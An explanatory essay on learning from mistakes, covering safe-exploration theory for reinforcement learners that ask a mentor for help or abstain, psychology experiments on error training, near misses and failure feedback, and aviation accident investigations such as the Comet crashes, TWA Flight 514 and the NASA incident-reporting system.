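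Reinforcement learning is a branch of AI in which programs learn by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Much of its theory assumes that a program can get from any situation to any other, so that no mistake is final. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020), Cohen, Catt and Hutter worked out what happens without that assumption.

Cohen and his colleagues considered agents that are guaranteed to do as well as possible in the long run, from wherever they find themselves, in any world that a computer could simulate. An agent that falls into a trap can still meet this requirement by making the best of the trap. The researchers proved that, with probability 1, such an agent will either be destroyed or become "incapacitated", meaning that it loses any lasting opportunity to destroy itself. They call this a loss of capacity because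 an agent that can do a great deal in the real world can usually find some way to destroy itself.

The proof starts with an agent that tries something ten times and then stops. There is a possible world that looks the same up to that point, but in which the eleventh try brings perfect rewards for ever. An agent that has to do well in every possible world can't ignore this one, so it must try again. The same argument applies after every later try, so the agent tries everything infinitely often. If one of those things has even a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of survival falls to zero.

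The theorem assumes that the real world never offers an endless supply of near-maximum rewards, because an agent that found one could reasonably stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues note, however, that existing agents of this kind explore enough for the result to hold even without the assumption.

One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it very unlikely and did not try, but it bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful and would never find out. A Bayesian agent can make the same decision, as an example from the paper shows. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, or else gives 0 forever. The agent initially assigns a probability of one half to "forever", and a single early test is worth making. If it tries the uncertain action at step 100 and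 gets 0, that probability rises to 102/103. Further tests are then worth less than the sure 0.5, so the agent stops. It may be wrong and never find out, which is the hot stove effect again, but here it results from a sensible decision.

The result concerns the infinite long run, so it does not imply that a curious agent will soon suffer a disaster. It matters in practice because it shows that learning theorists had been pursuing the wrong goal for dangerous environments. The theorem does not apply to an agent that gives up trying to do well in every conceivable world, but such an agent needs some other way to decide what to leave untried.

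### Learning by asking for help

Cohen and colleagues proposed an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. When the agent expects to learn a lot from exploring, it lets the mentor choose the action and observes the result. Otherwise it takes the action it currently estimates to be best. In the long run, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers to the mentor falls to zero. But it has to consider every computable theory of its world, which no real computer can do.

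Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, looked for a guarantee that did not need this. In their model, the learner sees a situation on each turn and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. Every action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the learner's overall chance of survival is the product of these chances across the actions taken. The learner never sees these chances, which is realistic because a driver who gets home safely does not learn how close they came to crashing. Regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus the learner's.

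The learner also needs a way to apply the mentor's answers to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume that if the mentor's action was right in one situation, taking it in another adds risk at most proportional to how different the two situations are. They call this local generalization.

Researchers have proved that, even with a perfectly safe mentor, if the learner asks questions on an ever smaller share of its turns, its chance of catastrophe approaches 100 per cent in the worst case. To avoid this, it has to keep asking at a steady rate for as long as it runs.

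To see why, imagine that situations lie along a line from 0 to 1, divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky, and the answer for one section reveals nothing about the next. Suppose the learner has a million turns and asks 1,000 questions. At least 9,000 sections then contain no question, so the learner has to guess in them, and it guesses wrong on about 450,000 turns. If risk changes by at most one unit along the whole line, the average risk of a wrong guess is only 1 in 40,000, but that many wrong guesses leave the learner with about 1 chance in 77,000 of surviving.

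In this example 10,000 well-placed questions would have been enough, but the sections could have been narrower. Narrower sections make each wrong guess less dangerous but require more questions, and the danger becomes tolerable only when there are about as many sections as turns.

The outlook is much better when the mentor follows a rule that the learner can work out. Suppose a surgeon operates on every tumour above a certain width, and the learner knows there is a cut-off but not what it is. The learner needs to ask only about tumours in the range where the cut-off could lie, and each answer narrows that range. More generally, Plaut and colleagues require the set of rules the mentor might follow to be "learnable", which they define using standard measures of how varied a set of rules is. For one of these measures, they also require that no adversary can pick the exact situations the learner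 will face.

The algorithm keeps a list of possible rules and gives more weight to those that have matched the mentor's answers. It occasionally queries the mentor at random to update the weights. It also queries the mentor whenever the current situation is too unlike any in which the mentor has recommended the action the algorithm is about to take. Updating the weights limits the number of mistakes, and querying in unfamiliar situations limits how dangerous each mistake can be. For a longer run, the algorithm sets a stricter standard of similarity at the start. As the planned number of turns grows, the total extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of turns with a query both approach zero.

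A learner can easily avoid catastrophe by doing nothing useful. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) went further in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, aiming for a learner that earns high rewards as well as survives. They also let actions affect which situations come next, so a bad action can leave the learner permanently worse off.

The proof splits the learner's regret into two parts: the loss from ending up in worse situations than the mentor would have reached, and the loss from choosing worse actions in the situations it does reach. An algorithm that reliably avoids catastrophe limits both losses, so its average reward approaches the mentor's while it asks for help on a shrinking share of turns. The researchers know of no earlier proof of this result for a learner that faces an unlimited range of situations and cannot start again.

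The learner can still need to ask an enormous number of questions. If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, the bound on questions over T turns grows roughly as T raised to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Ignoring constants, the bound for a million turns is about 32,000 questions when n is 1 and about 534,000 when n is 10. Describing a real situation usually takes far more than ten numbers. Starting with a set of examples would reduce the number of questions, but the researchers do not consider the algorithm ready for practical use.

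### Declining to act

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies a learner that has nobody to ask for help and can only act or abstain. Abstaining always gives a reward of 0. Acting gives at most 1, but the possible loss is unlimited. The learner knows that acting is worthwhile in one familiar situation, and that the reward for acting changes at a limited rate as situations become less familiar.

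They first showed that a learner that always acts on its first turn can have an infinite expected loss if very unfamiliar situations are common enough. Many ordinary bandit rules, including UCB1, begin by trying every option. But if all the situations the learner meets are far from the familiar one, no rule, however cautious, can guarantee that its average regret will shrink, because acting might be disastrous, abstaining might waste a great opportunity, and the learner has no safe way to find out which is true.

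Between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut's algorithm draws a boundary around the familiar situation. The learner is pessimistic outside the boundary, where errors might not be tolerable, and always abstains there. Inside, where errors are tolerable, it is optimistic. It divides the space into small boxes and acts in each one until the results show, with high confidence, that acting there does harm. The boundary moves outwards slowly as the planned number of turns grows, and going from a thousand turns to a million only doubles its distance from the centre. If situations keep coming from the same source, average regret shrinks towards zero.

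This is close to a mathematical version of the advice to keep the harm from errors small. The learner makes many mistakes, but only where it knows that none can do too much harm. Elsewhere it abstains, and because abstaining does not reveal what would have happened, it learns nothing about those areas and misses anything valuable there.

The model also assumes that doing nothing is safe, which is often false. A pilot whose engine has failed can't safely do nothing, and neither can a surgeon halfway through an operation. Liaw and Plaut also point out that any given loss in their model, even a catastrophe, would be recoverable over a long enough run, whereas death would not.

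Abstaining too often is also a problem. In *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (2026), an algorithm consults a set of weighted prediction rules and abstains when the rules that abstain hold more than a certain share of the weight. A threshold of one half doubles the bounds on both wrong answers and abstention errors. A threshold of one tenth multiplies the bound on wrong answers by only about 1.1, but the bound on abstention errors by 10. The bounds are on the number of mistakes, so a fatal wrong answer counts the same as a harmless one.

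### What the guarantees take for granted

The results on asking for help compare the learner with its mentor, so they show that the learner is safe only when the mentor is nearly always safe. A learner can match a reckless mentor and still cause a disaster. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that if nobody can supply a mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better not to use the technology for that purpose.

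Researchers have started to study learners that don't have to copy the expert's answer. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) describes a learner that takes a penalty to see an expert's answer and then decides whether to correct it. Over time, its average performance approaches that of an ideal learner that already knows which corrections to make. But the proof assumes a limit on the loss from any turn, so it covers fallible experts when errors are recoverable. The work on catastrophe covers unrecoverable errors when the expert is reliable. Neither result covers the hardest case, in which the expert is fallible and the error can't be undone.

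The mentor's knowledge may itself have come from harmful errors. An experienced pilot, for example, knows how to handle a failed engine partly because other pilots handled one badly. The theorems show how a learner can avoid repeating errors that someone else has already learned from. They don't show how the first person could have learned the same lesson without serious harm, or what to do when nobody has learned it yet.

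The assumption about similar situations can also fail. Adding a few more people to a crowd on a footbridge may make no difference, or it may start the bridge swaying. Plaut and colleagues discuss the example of a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which probably carry much the same risk of cancer. They say that if the risk did jump at 3 mm, a good description would distinguish the two cases. That is a fair answer, but the learner must then be able to recognise the difference before it has seen the harm. They show that without some assumption about similar situations, avoiding catastrophe can be impossible even when the mentor's rule is learnable.

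In practice, the learner has to notice when a situation is unfamiliar, and the proofs assume that it measures this perfectly. Plaut presents this problem as a central open question in his research agenda, *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*. He writes that researchers have studied it widely for tasks such as classifying images, but less for AI systems that act, which he considers the most dangerous kind.

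The models also leave out one of the most common ways people learn about danger, which is by surviving a smaller harm. Someone who has had serious but not fatal food poisoning may be more careful with food afterwards, and so avoid a meal that would have killed them. Plaut and colleagues give this example and say that their model does not capture it. Their learner learns about catastrophe only from the mentor's answers.

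## Experiments on people who learn from errors and near misses

People can overlook an error, misread it or feel too embarrassed to think about it, whereas the learners in mathematical models use every result they see. To measure how much people learn from minor errors, researchers can randomly assign some people to training in which they make errors and others to training in which they avoid them, then give everyone the same test. If one group does clearly better, the training is the likely cause, because the groups were formed at random.

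Researchers can't assign volunteers to make high-stakes errors, such as crashing a real aircraft, so their experiments compare low-stakes errors with few or no errors, or near misses with successes and imagined failures. These experiments can show that people learn from low-stakes errors, but not whether they would have learned more from high-stakes ones.

### Training that encourages errors

Most software tutorials lead the learner through every step to prevent errors. In error management training, the trainer explains only the basics of a program and then sets difficult tasks without saying how to solve them, so people are almost certain to make errors. The trainer tells them to expect errors and repeats slogans such as "The more errors you make, the more you learn!" When they make one, the trainer reminds them to think about it but does not help them fix it.

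Supporters of error management training think that people work from a mental model of what they are using, and that they find out where the model is wrong by making errors. Someone who knows how paper travels through a photocopier can clear a jam, while someone who has only memorised which buttons to press may be stuck. The psychologist Albert Bandura instead wanted guidance to spare learners wasted effort and the pain it causes.

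Keith and Frese's *Effectiveness of Error Management Training* (2008) combined 24 studies with 2,183 participants. The overall benefit of the training was 0.44 in Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who had error management training did better than about 67 per cent of those who had another kind.

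| Studies | Number of studies | Average benefit (d) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 24 | 0.44 |
| Tested people during training | 4 | −0.15 |
| Tested people after training | 20 | 0.56 |
| Used test tasks similar to the training tasks | 13 | 0.20 |
| Used test tasks that needed a new solution | 11 | 0.80 |
| Compared with step-by-step instruction | 16 | 0.58 |
| Compared with exploring without encouragement to make errors | 13 | 0.19 |

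The error group did slightly worse during training, though the difference could easily be due to chance, and a trainer who judged the method by performance in the session would see no benefit. The benefit came afterwards and was largest when people had to adapt what they had learned to a new kind of problem. On these tasks, the average person in the error group did better than about 79 per cent of the comparison group, compared with about 58 per cent on familiar tasks.

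Results varied widely between studies, from a benefit of 1.44 to a disadvantage of 0.73. In the study with the worst result, people learned to search electronic databases, and those who had a trainer to guide and correct them did much better. A database returns a list of records even for a bad search, so a beginner may not notice the mistake. Across all the studies, the average benefit was 0.56 when a task made errors obvious and 0.19 when it did not, although this difference could be due to chance.

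There are reasons to be careful with these averages. In 21 of the 24 studies, people learned to use software or search databases, and in the other three they did decision-making tasks on a computer. None measured how well people later did their jobs. When a study had tests of different difficulty, Keith and Frese counted only the hardest, where their theory predicts the most benefit. Frese had also co-written six of the studies. However, 11 of the studies were unpublished, so the result does not depend only on the successes that journals chose to print.

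### Learning to read head scans

People who have error management training make more errors than people who follow instructions, but they are also more active, and either difference could explain why they learn more. Aliaga, Bavolek and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in *Error Management Training and Adaptive Expertise in Learning Computed Tomography Interpretation* (2024). They recruited 212 emergency medicine residents, qualified doctors training in the specialty, from seven American programmes. The residents spent an hour online learning to recognise bleeding and raised pressure in head scans.

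All participants saw the same nine teaching cases and read the same explanations. One group first answered hard questions about each scan, such as what type of bleeding it showed and where. A second group answered easy questions, such as whether there was any bleeding. The third group answered no questions and went straight to the explanations, which showed them what to look for. Everyone then had an hour to take a test that mixed cases much like the teaching ones with cases that were quite different.

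| Training | Wrong answers in training | Score on novel cases | Score on familiar cases | Residents who finished the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard questions first | 51.4% | 60.6% | 75.1% | 45 of 70 |
| Easy questions first | 15.8% | 45.2% | 73.6% | 48 of 71 |
| Explanation only | – | 40.9% | 74.4% | 57 of 71 |

The three groups did equally well on familiar cases. On novel cases, the residents who had answered hard questions scored about 15 points more than those who had answered easy ones, and about 20 points more than those who had only read the explanations. Answering easy questions was not clearly better than reading alone, so being active was not enough to improve the residents' scores.

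Aliaga and colleagues also attributed 87.2 per cent of the advantage of hard questions over easy ones to the number of errors residents made in training. This figure is less reliable than the test scores, because the trial randomized who got the hard questions but not how many errors each resident made. Hard questions also make people look more closely, and naming the type and location of a bleed is useful practice even for someone who gets it right. The trial is good evidence for asking hard questions before explaining the answers, but it can't fully separate the effect of the errors from that of the difficulty.

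Among residents who had answered hard questions, those in their first year made the most errors in training but then scored highest on the novel cases, ahead of colleagues with two or three more years of experience. The researchers had not expected this, and suggested that newcomers may learn more easily from their mistakes, or that the questions were too easy to make the senior residents think.

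Only 150 of the 212 residents finished the test, and more dropped out of the two groups that had to answer questions. If the less motivated residents dropped out, the training would look better than it was. This probably does not explain the whole result. The two question groups had similar completion rates, 64 and 68 per cent, so dropout is a poor explanation for the gap between them. If the missing residents in the easy-question group would have scored as well as those who finished, the 25 missing from the hard-question group would have had to average about 17 per cent on the novel cases to cancel out that group's lead. Under the same assumption about the explanation-only group, they would have had to average about 5 per cent to cancel out the lead over that group.

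Nobody supervised the test, so some residents may have shared answers, though this would probably have made the groups look more alike. A more serious limitation is that they took the test straight after the lesson. The trial does not show whether they would still read scans better a month later, or with a real patient waiting.

### When encouragement makes little difference

A trial of resuscitation training gave a less encouraging result. Schmidt, Schauwinhold and colleagues (2024), in *Safety management within the scope of teaching practical clinical skills*, studied 430 first-year students of medicine and related subjects in Germany. A tutor demonstrated and explained resuscitation, and the students then talked the tutor through each step. Just before they practised on a manikin, one group watched a video telling them that errors were an important part of learning, a second watched one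 telling them to avoid errors, and a third watched no video.

A week later, the researchers measured whether the students pressed on the manikin's chest at the right speed and depth. About 43 per cent of the students who had been told that errors were useful got the speed right, compared with 46 per cent of those told to avoid errors and 47 per cent of those told neither. The researchers had decided in advance to treat differences of less than 19 percentage points as unimportant, because results on the same course had varied by that much before. By this standard the groups were equivalent, but a difference smaller than 19 points could still matter to patients.

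After the training, 63.8 per cent of the first group pressed to the right depth, compared with about 40 per cent of each of the other groups. In a test before the training, 46.4 per cent of the first group had got the depth right, compared with 27.2 per cent of those whom the video later told to avoid errors. So 19 points of the final 23-point gap between these two groups existed before anyone saw a video. Schmidt and colleagues acknowledged that this could have biased the result. The trial gives little reason to think that encouraging errors either helps or does harm.

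This does not necessarily contradict the trial with head scans. The German students all learned the correct method before they practised, and a device showed all of them how fast and deep they were pressing. Even those trying to avoid errors could make some and correct them. The test also used the same skill as the training, and Keith and Frese had found only a small benefit on familiar tasks. A video and a poster may be too weak to change how people practise.

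Aliaga and colleagues cited related research on the "derring effect", in which people remember the right answer better if they first write down a wrong one on purpose, even with the right one in front of them. Only one research group had shown this effect. *Erring on the side of caution* (2025) describes two independent attempts to reproduce it, both of which failed.

They also cited *Knowing what you don't know makes failure productive* (Loibl and Rummel, 2014), which found that it mattered whether students tried a problem before or after instruction and whether the teacher built on typical student solutions. Loibl and another colleague found neither effect in a 2024 study of reasoning about probabilities. These null results do not undermine the scores in the head-scan trial, but they make it riskier to assume that errors help people learn in every subject.

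### Near misses that feel like successes

In training, people learn of their errors from a teacher or a computer, but after a near miss they often have to notice the error themselves, and the good outcome makes that harder.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate the manager of a space project. The manager's decisions led to a success, a failure or a near miss, in which luck helped prevent failure. Participants judged the outcome more than the decisions, since they rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success but gave clearly different ratings after a failure.

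In further experiments, participants ran the daily operations of a simulated vehicle whose wheels could be damaged, and the students among them were paid according to their results. Everyone saw the same information about past failures, but one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often. The hot stove effect makes people avoid an option after one bad result, but here good luck encouraged participants to keep taking a risk.

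People can reasonably feel somewhat reassured after a lucky escape. Suppose a driver thinks the chance of crashing on an icy road is equally likely to be 10 per cent or 40 per cent per trip, an average risk of 25 per cent. After one safe trip, the driver should think the lower figure is 60 per cent likely to be right, which reduces the average risk to 22 per cent. But if the car skidded and stopped just short of a ditch, the driver may have good reason to think the risk is higher than before the trip, because skids are probably more common on a road with the higher crash rate.

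Dillon and Tinsley considered whether their participants were making a sensible adjustment of this kind. They concluded that people felt safer after a near miss without necessarily believing that the probability of failure had fallen, so someone can act on that feeling even when they know the odds.

How people interpret a near miss affects how much risk they take afterwards. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, tested this in experiments about evacuating for a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen underestimated the danger and took more risks, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. The pattern held among people with different amounts of real experience of the hazards.

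In a later experiment, Dillon and Tinsley (2015), in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, found that people who knew only of a harmless near miss, such as a hurricane that missed their street, were less likely to protect themselves from the next hurricane than people who knew of no near miss. This did not happen among people who knew of a near miss with obvious bad consequences, such as a hurricane that missed their street but dropped a tree on a neighbour's car. The harmless near miss made people more optimistic, but not more willing to take risks in general.

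A near miss can reveal the same fault as a disaster while doing almost no damage, but people pay attention to a disaster partly because of the damage. This is a problem for the argument that people should learn from errors that do little harm. The experiments suggest that a clear description of what nearly happened can draw some of the same attention. But most participants read about an imaginary danger and decided what they would do. A real evacuation costs money and disrupts sleep, and a family that has already evacuated twice for nothing may be harder to persuade.

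People can also take near misses too seriously. AIHA's *interpreting near misses*, from an American association of workplace health specialists, points out that people often can't tell a warning from a false alarm, even after an accident. Safety professionals may conclude from a series of near misses that an accident is "overdue", just as a roulette player may think a number is due because it hasn't come up all night. A near miss can be good evidence that a system is more dangerous than it seemed, but a run of luck does not itself make the next accident more likely.

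Experiments on individuals also can't show whether an organisation will act on what its members notice. An engineer may recognise a near miss but fail to convince a manager who has a deadline. Peter Madsen, a business professor, began studying NASA's attitudes to safety after the space shuttle *Columbia* broke apart in 2003. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* reports that he and his colleagues found NASA recognised more near misses when people stressed the importance of a project and when leaders stressed safety over goals such as efficiency. According to Georgetown McDonough School of Business, Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley have also studied how airlines respond to near misses.

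### Lucky successes and unlucky failures

A near miss is a kind of lucky success, where someone does the wrong thing but it turns out well by chance. People can also do the right thing and fail through bad luck. In *Learning in a noisy world*, Chen, Jeong and Rigolizzo (2026) plan to test whether lucky successes or unlucky failures mislead people more. They expect lucky successes to do more harm, especially at the start, when people have little other experience to compare them with.

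So far they have reported only two pilot studies of what people believe. In one, 412 people read the same message from a buyer asking for a 20 per cent discount. Half learned that the message had worked and half that it had failed. On a scale from 1 to 5, the first group gave it an average of 3.46 for how much it taught them about negotiating, and the second group gave it 2.71. The first group was also more confident that they knew the reason for the outcome.

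The other pilot study gave weaker support. Its 200 participants estimated, on average, that lucky successes and unlucky failures were about equally common, though 45 per cent thought that unlucky failures were more common and 36 per cent thought the opposite. Neither study shows that people learn less after a lucky success. To test this, the researchers plan to give 800 people three practice negotiations, some with a misleading first result, and then check whether they have worked out which style of message is more effective.

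### Do people ignore their own failures?

Lauren Eskreis-Winkler and Ayelet Fishbach argue that people learn surprisingly little from their failures, even when the failures contain all the information they need. *Not Learning From Failure* (2019) reported five studies with 1,674 participants. In one task, people guessed which of two characters from an ancient script meant "animal". The computer told some people that they were right and others that they were wrong, whatever they had chosen. Either response revealed the answer, since there were only two options.

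After three such questions, people saw the same pairs again and had to pick the character in each pair that stood for a non-living object. The right answer was always the character that did not stand for the living thing. People told that their first guesses were right scored about 20 percentage points higher than people told that theirs were wrong. Those who had failed also remembered fewer of their own answers. The researchers concluded that people stop paying attention after failure because it hurts their pride.

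Keith, Horvath and colleagues reproduced this result in two experiments with 520 people in *Failure to Learn From Failure Is Mitigated* (2021), although the gap was smaller when they presented the results as losses or told people the correct answer. Gok and Fyfe ran six more experiments with 1,306 people for *Learning from failure* (2024) and again found that people did worse after hearing they had failed.

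However, Spiller (2025), in *Commentary on Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2019)*, found a serious problem with the task. Someone who has learned nothing may still answer consistently. For example, a person who guessed that the first character meant "animal" will naturally guess that the second means an object. This second answer counts as correct if the computer marked the first guess right, but as an error if it marked the first guess wrong.

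Suppose half of the people learn from the feedback, whether they succeeded or failed. Of those who learn nothing, 70 per cent repeat their first answer. The average score is then 50 + 0.7 × 50 = 85 per cent after success and 50 + 0.3 × 50 = 65 per cent after failure. The scores differ by 20 points even though both groups learned the same amount.

Spiller then gave about 400 people a version of the task with no feedback, so they could not learn from it. After they had finished, he randomly labelled each person a "success" or a "failure" and marked their answers accordingly. The "successes" scored 86 per cent and the "failures" 11 per cent. He also ran experiments with feedback, using characters that led people to choose the same one both times. People in these experiments appeared to learn less from success than from failure, which is hard to explain by hurt pride.

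In *Reply to “A Tendency to Answer Consistently”*, the original researchers agreed with Spiller that consistent answers can explain the result in some versions of the task, but disagreed that they explain it in the original. They said some explanations for consistency assume that people stick to their first intuition when they get new information, and that this assumption did not apply to the original task.

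Spiller has shown that the task can produce a large gap without any difference in learning, but not that this is what happened in 2019. Repeating the experiment with the same task doesn't settle the matter, because it would have the same scoring problem. Nobody can say with confidence how much people's pride stops them learning from their errors until researchers have a test in which a consistent guess earns no more marks after success than after failure.

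In a later review, Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach argued that failure can also teach less for a simpler reason: it gives less direct information, so people find it harder to use. If one of ten keys opens a lock, trying the right key shows which one works, but trying a wrong key still leaves nine possibilities. In 2024, Eskreis-Winkler and three colleagues argued that people exaggerate the benefits of failure. People may believe that they can learn a lot from failure in general and still find little to learn from a particular one, as the people who read the unsuccessful request for a discount did.

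Other people's failures may be easier to face than one's own. In the 2019 studies, people learned as much from someone else's failures as from someone else's successes, although Spiller argued that related problems could explain all of the original results. Keith and Frese describe an experiment with firefighters that used stories based on real incidents. One group of trainees read about fires at which the person in charge had made errors, such as underestimating the people and equipment needed, and another group read about fires that had been handled well. When both groups then read about new fires, the trainees who had studied errors spotted more of the problems.

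## Accident investigations in aviation

The aviation industry, like the trainee firefighters, studies other people's errors. After an airliner crashes, investigators work out why and publish their findings, and regulators can then order changes to every aircraft of the same type. Taleb's claim that each plane crash makes the next one less likely depends on investigators and regulators doing this work.

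### How a crash becomes a lesson

Investigators begin with the wreckage. Torn metal can show which part broke first, and the positions of the pieces help to establish where the aircraft came apart. Airliners also carry a flight data recorder, which logs measurements such as height and speed, and a cockpit voice recorder. Investigators compare the recordings with radar tracks, maintenance records and interviews, then often try to reproduce the failure in a laboratory or simulator. A large case needs many kinds of expert. *Preventing the Next Tragedy* (Francis, 2026) reports that the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) formed 13 specialist groups to study a 2025 collision over Washington.

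Under international rules, the only purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. Witnesses who expect to be punished for their answers have good reason to say little. The rules also recommend that investigators publish a final report within twelve months if they can (Wood, 2026, *NTSB Final Report*).

Many countries keep the accident investigator separate from the regulator, because the regulator's own decisions may have helped to cause the crash. In the United States, the NTSB investigates accidents, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the safety rules and runs air traffic control. This separation leaves the NTSB free to criticise the FAA, but the NTSB can only recommend changes, and the FAA can ignore its recommendations. If the FAA decides to act, it can issue an airworthiness directive, which legally requires every operator of an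 aircraft type to inspect its aircraft, modify them or stop flying them.

### The Comet and the test that misled its maker

In May 1952 the de Havilland Comet became the first jet airliner in scheduled passenger service. It cruised above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners, so its cabin had to hold air at a much higher pressure than the air outside. The cabin walls stretched slightly on every climb and relaxed on every descent. Repeated loads like these can cause metal fatigue, in which cracks start and grow even though no single load could break the metal.

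On 10 January 1954, a Comet known as Yoke Peter broke up near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people aboard. The British Overseas Airways Corporation, which owned the aircraft, stopped its Comet passenger flights. A committee from the airline, the manufacturer and the body that advised on airworthiness listed possible causes, including engine fire, damaged controls and fatigue in the wings. The committee thought fire was the most likely cause and had no reason to suspect the main structure of the cabin. Engineers then modified the fleet to guard against every cause on the list.

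Passenger flights resumed on 23 March. Sixteen days later a second Comet, Yoke Yoke, broke up near Naples, killing all 21 people aboard.

The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) describes how researchers at the Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government laboratory, put a third Comet, Yoke Uncle, into a huge tank. They filled the tank and the cabin with water, then repeatedly pumped more water into the cabin to imitate the pressure changes of a flight. They used water because it hardly compresses, so a burst would do far less damage than with air. A burst with air would have had the force of a 500-pound bomb and would probably have destroyed the evidence of where it began.

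Yoke Uncle had already made 1,230 pressurised flights. After the equivalent of 1,830 more, its cabin split open from the corner of a window, where the researchers found signs of fatigue.

| Cabin | Pressure cycles before it failed |
|---|---|
| Yoke Yoke, lost near Naples | 900 |
| Yoke Peter, lost near Elba | 1,290 |
| Yoke Uncle, in service and then in the tank | 3,060 |
| De Havilland's test section, 1953 | about 18,000 |

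The wreckage supported the result. The Royal Navy searched the seabed off Elba with underwater television cameras, and salvage crews recovered about 70 per cent of Yoke Peter. An Italian fishing boat brought up a piece of the cabin roof with signs of fatigue near the corner of a window. Marks left on the wings by paint from the cabin showed that the cabin had burst while the wings were still whole. Yoke Yoke lay in much deeper water, so investigators inferred the cause of its loss mainly from the similarity of the two accidents.

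De Havilland tested a Comet section for fatigue in 1953, and it lasted about 18,000 cycles. But its engineers had already used that section for strength tests at up to twice the normal pressure. Those tests had permanently stretched the metal at the window corners, where the stress was greatest. According to the FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, this made the corners more resistant to fatigue than those of any Comet in service. The strength tests had gone well beyond the official requirements, which made the later fatigue test unreliable.

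The result would have been weak evidence even without this mistake. Experts told the inquiry that, under high stress, some cabins may last at least nine times as long as others built to the same drawings. If de Havilland had happened to test the longest-lasting cabin in such a range, the weakest might have failed after 2,000 flights, far short of the 10,000 the company was hoping for.

A tank test before the crashes could have taught the same lesson more cheaply. The one eventually run began about two months after the second crash and required only a used aircraft, a tank and a great deal of work. It is harder to say whether de Havilland should have known to run such a test earlier. Engineers did not realise until about mid-1952 that pressure cabins needed special precautions against fatigue. The company's chief structural engineer knew that earlier overloading might prolong the life of a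 test section, but he thought the margin was large enough because no Comet had then made more than about 800 pressurised flights. The inquiry found this reasonable given what people knew at the time.

The second Comet crash is harder to excuse than the first. The safety board advised the minister to let the Comets fly again, while admitting that nobody had found a satisfactory explanation for the first crash. Everyone involved had worked hard to fix the problems they could think of, but the many repairs did not make up for not knowing the cause.

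From 1956, British rules required manufacturers to test for fatigue on a complete cabin not previously used for strength tests. Researchers also kept learning from the remaining Comets without risking lives. Atkinson, Winkworth and Norris (1962) studied one of several Comet fuselages that researchers had received for experiments in *Behaviour of Skin Fatigue Cracks at the Corners of Windows*.

### TWA Flight 514 and a warning that did not travel

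On 1 December 1974 TWA Flight 514, a Boeing 727, was approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, through cloud. A controller cleared it for its approach while it was still 44 nautical miles away, without giving a minimum altitude. The captain thought this meant he could descend to 1,800 feet at once. On the way down he noticed that the chart gave a minimum of 3,400 feet for a nearby part of the route, but decided it did not apply. The pilots believed the controller would not have cleared them unless the way was safe, and the controller believed that avoiding high ground was the pilots' job. The aircraft flew into Mount Weather, killing all 92 people aboard.

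Another airline's crew had made the same mistake about six weeks earlier. According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report, Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975), they descended early to 1,800 feet, landed safely, and discovered their error only when they looked at the chart again. The Flight Safety Foundation identifies the airline as United and cites an account that the crew narrowly missed the same mountaintop.

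The crew reported the error through a programme that let pilots report anonymously. The airline contacted the FAA's staff at Dulles and asked several of its own pilots to look at the chart. They all read it correctly, so the airline saw no need to recommend changes. It sent a warning to its own crews, but not to TWA's pilots.

The FAA had other warnings. The US Air Force and TWA itself had told it that pilots could misunderstand the words "cleared for the approach". About half an hour before the crash, the captain of another flight received a similar clearance and asked the controller for the minimum altitude. The captain accepted a different kind of approach and landed without trouble.

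Airlines could therefore have learned this lesson with very little loss, and one already had. The crash looks unavoidable only if we assume that airlines would not share such lessons.

Afterwards the FAA required controllers to give altitude limits in such clearances and ordered airlines to fit a device that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. The FAA's *Boeing 727-231* treats the device as the most significant change to follow the accident. It also lists a new system for reporting incidents before they become accidents.

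### Why the reporting system protects people

Witnesses told the NTSB that pilots and controllers kept quiet about unsafe conditions because they feared punishment. In May 1975 the FAA invited them to report problems and offered a limited waiver of penalties. Many still did not trust an agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA asked NASA, which had no power to punish them, to take over. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976.

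William Reynard, who directed the system, described it in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*. A pilot fills in a form explaining what happened, with the pilot's name on a detachable strip. An expert analyst reads the report and may phone the pilot with questions. NASA then sends the strip back to the pilot and removes any other names from the record.

The FAA promises not to ask NASA who sent a report and not to use the report as evidence against anyone. A pilot who has broken a rule can also avoid a fine or suspension by reporting it within ten days, if the violation was accidental and the pilot has had no other in the previous five years. Neither protection covers crimes or accidents.

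The FAA gives up the chance to punish some honest mistakes, and in return it hears about mistakes it might never have discovered. Reynard thought the promise about evidence was essential, but that a scheme might manage without the waiver of penalties. The FAA narrowed the original waiver in 1979. Reynard believed that keeping the broader version would eventually have ended the programme, because the FAA also had to enforce its rules.

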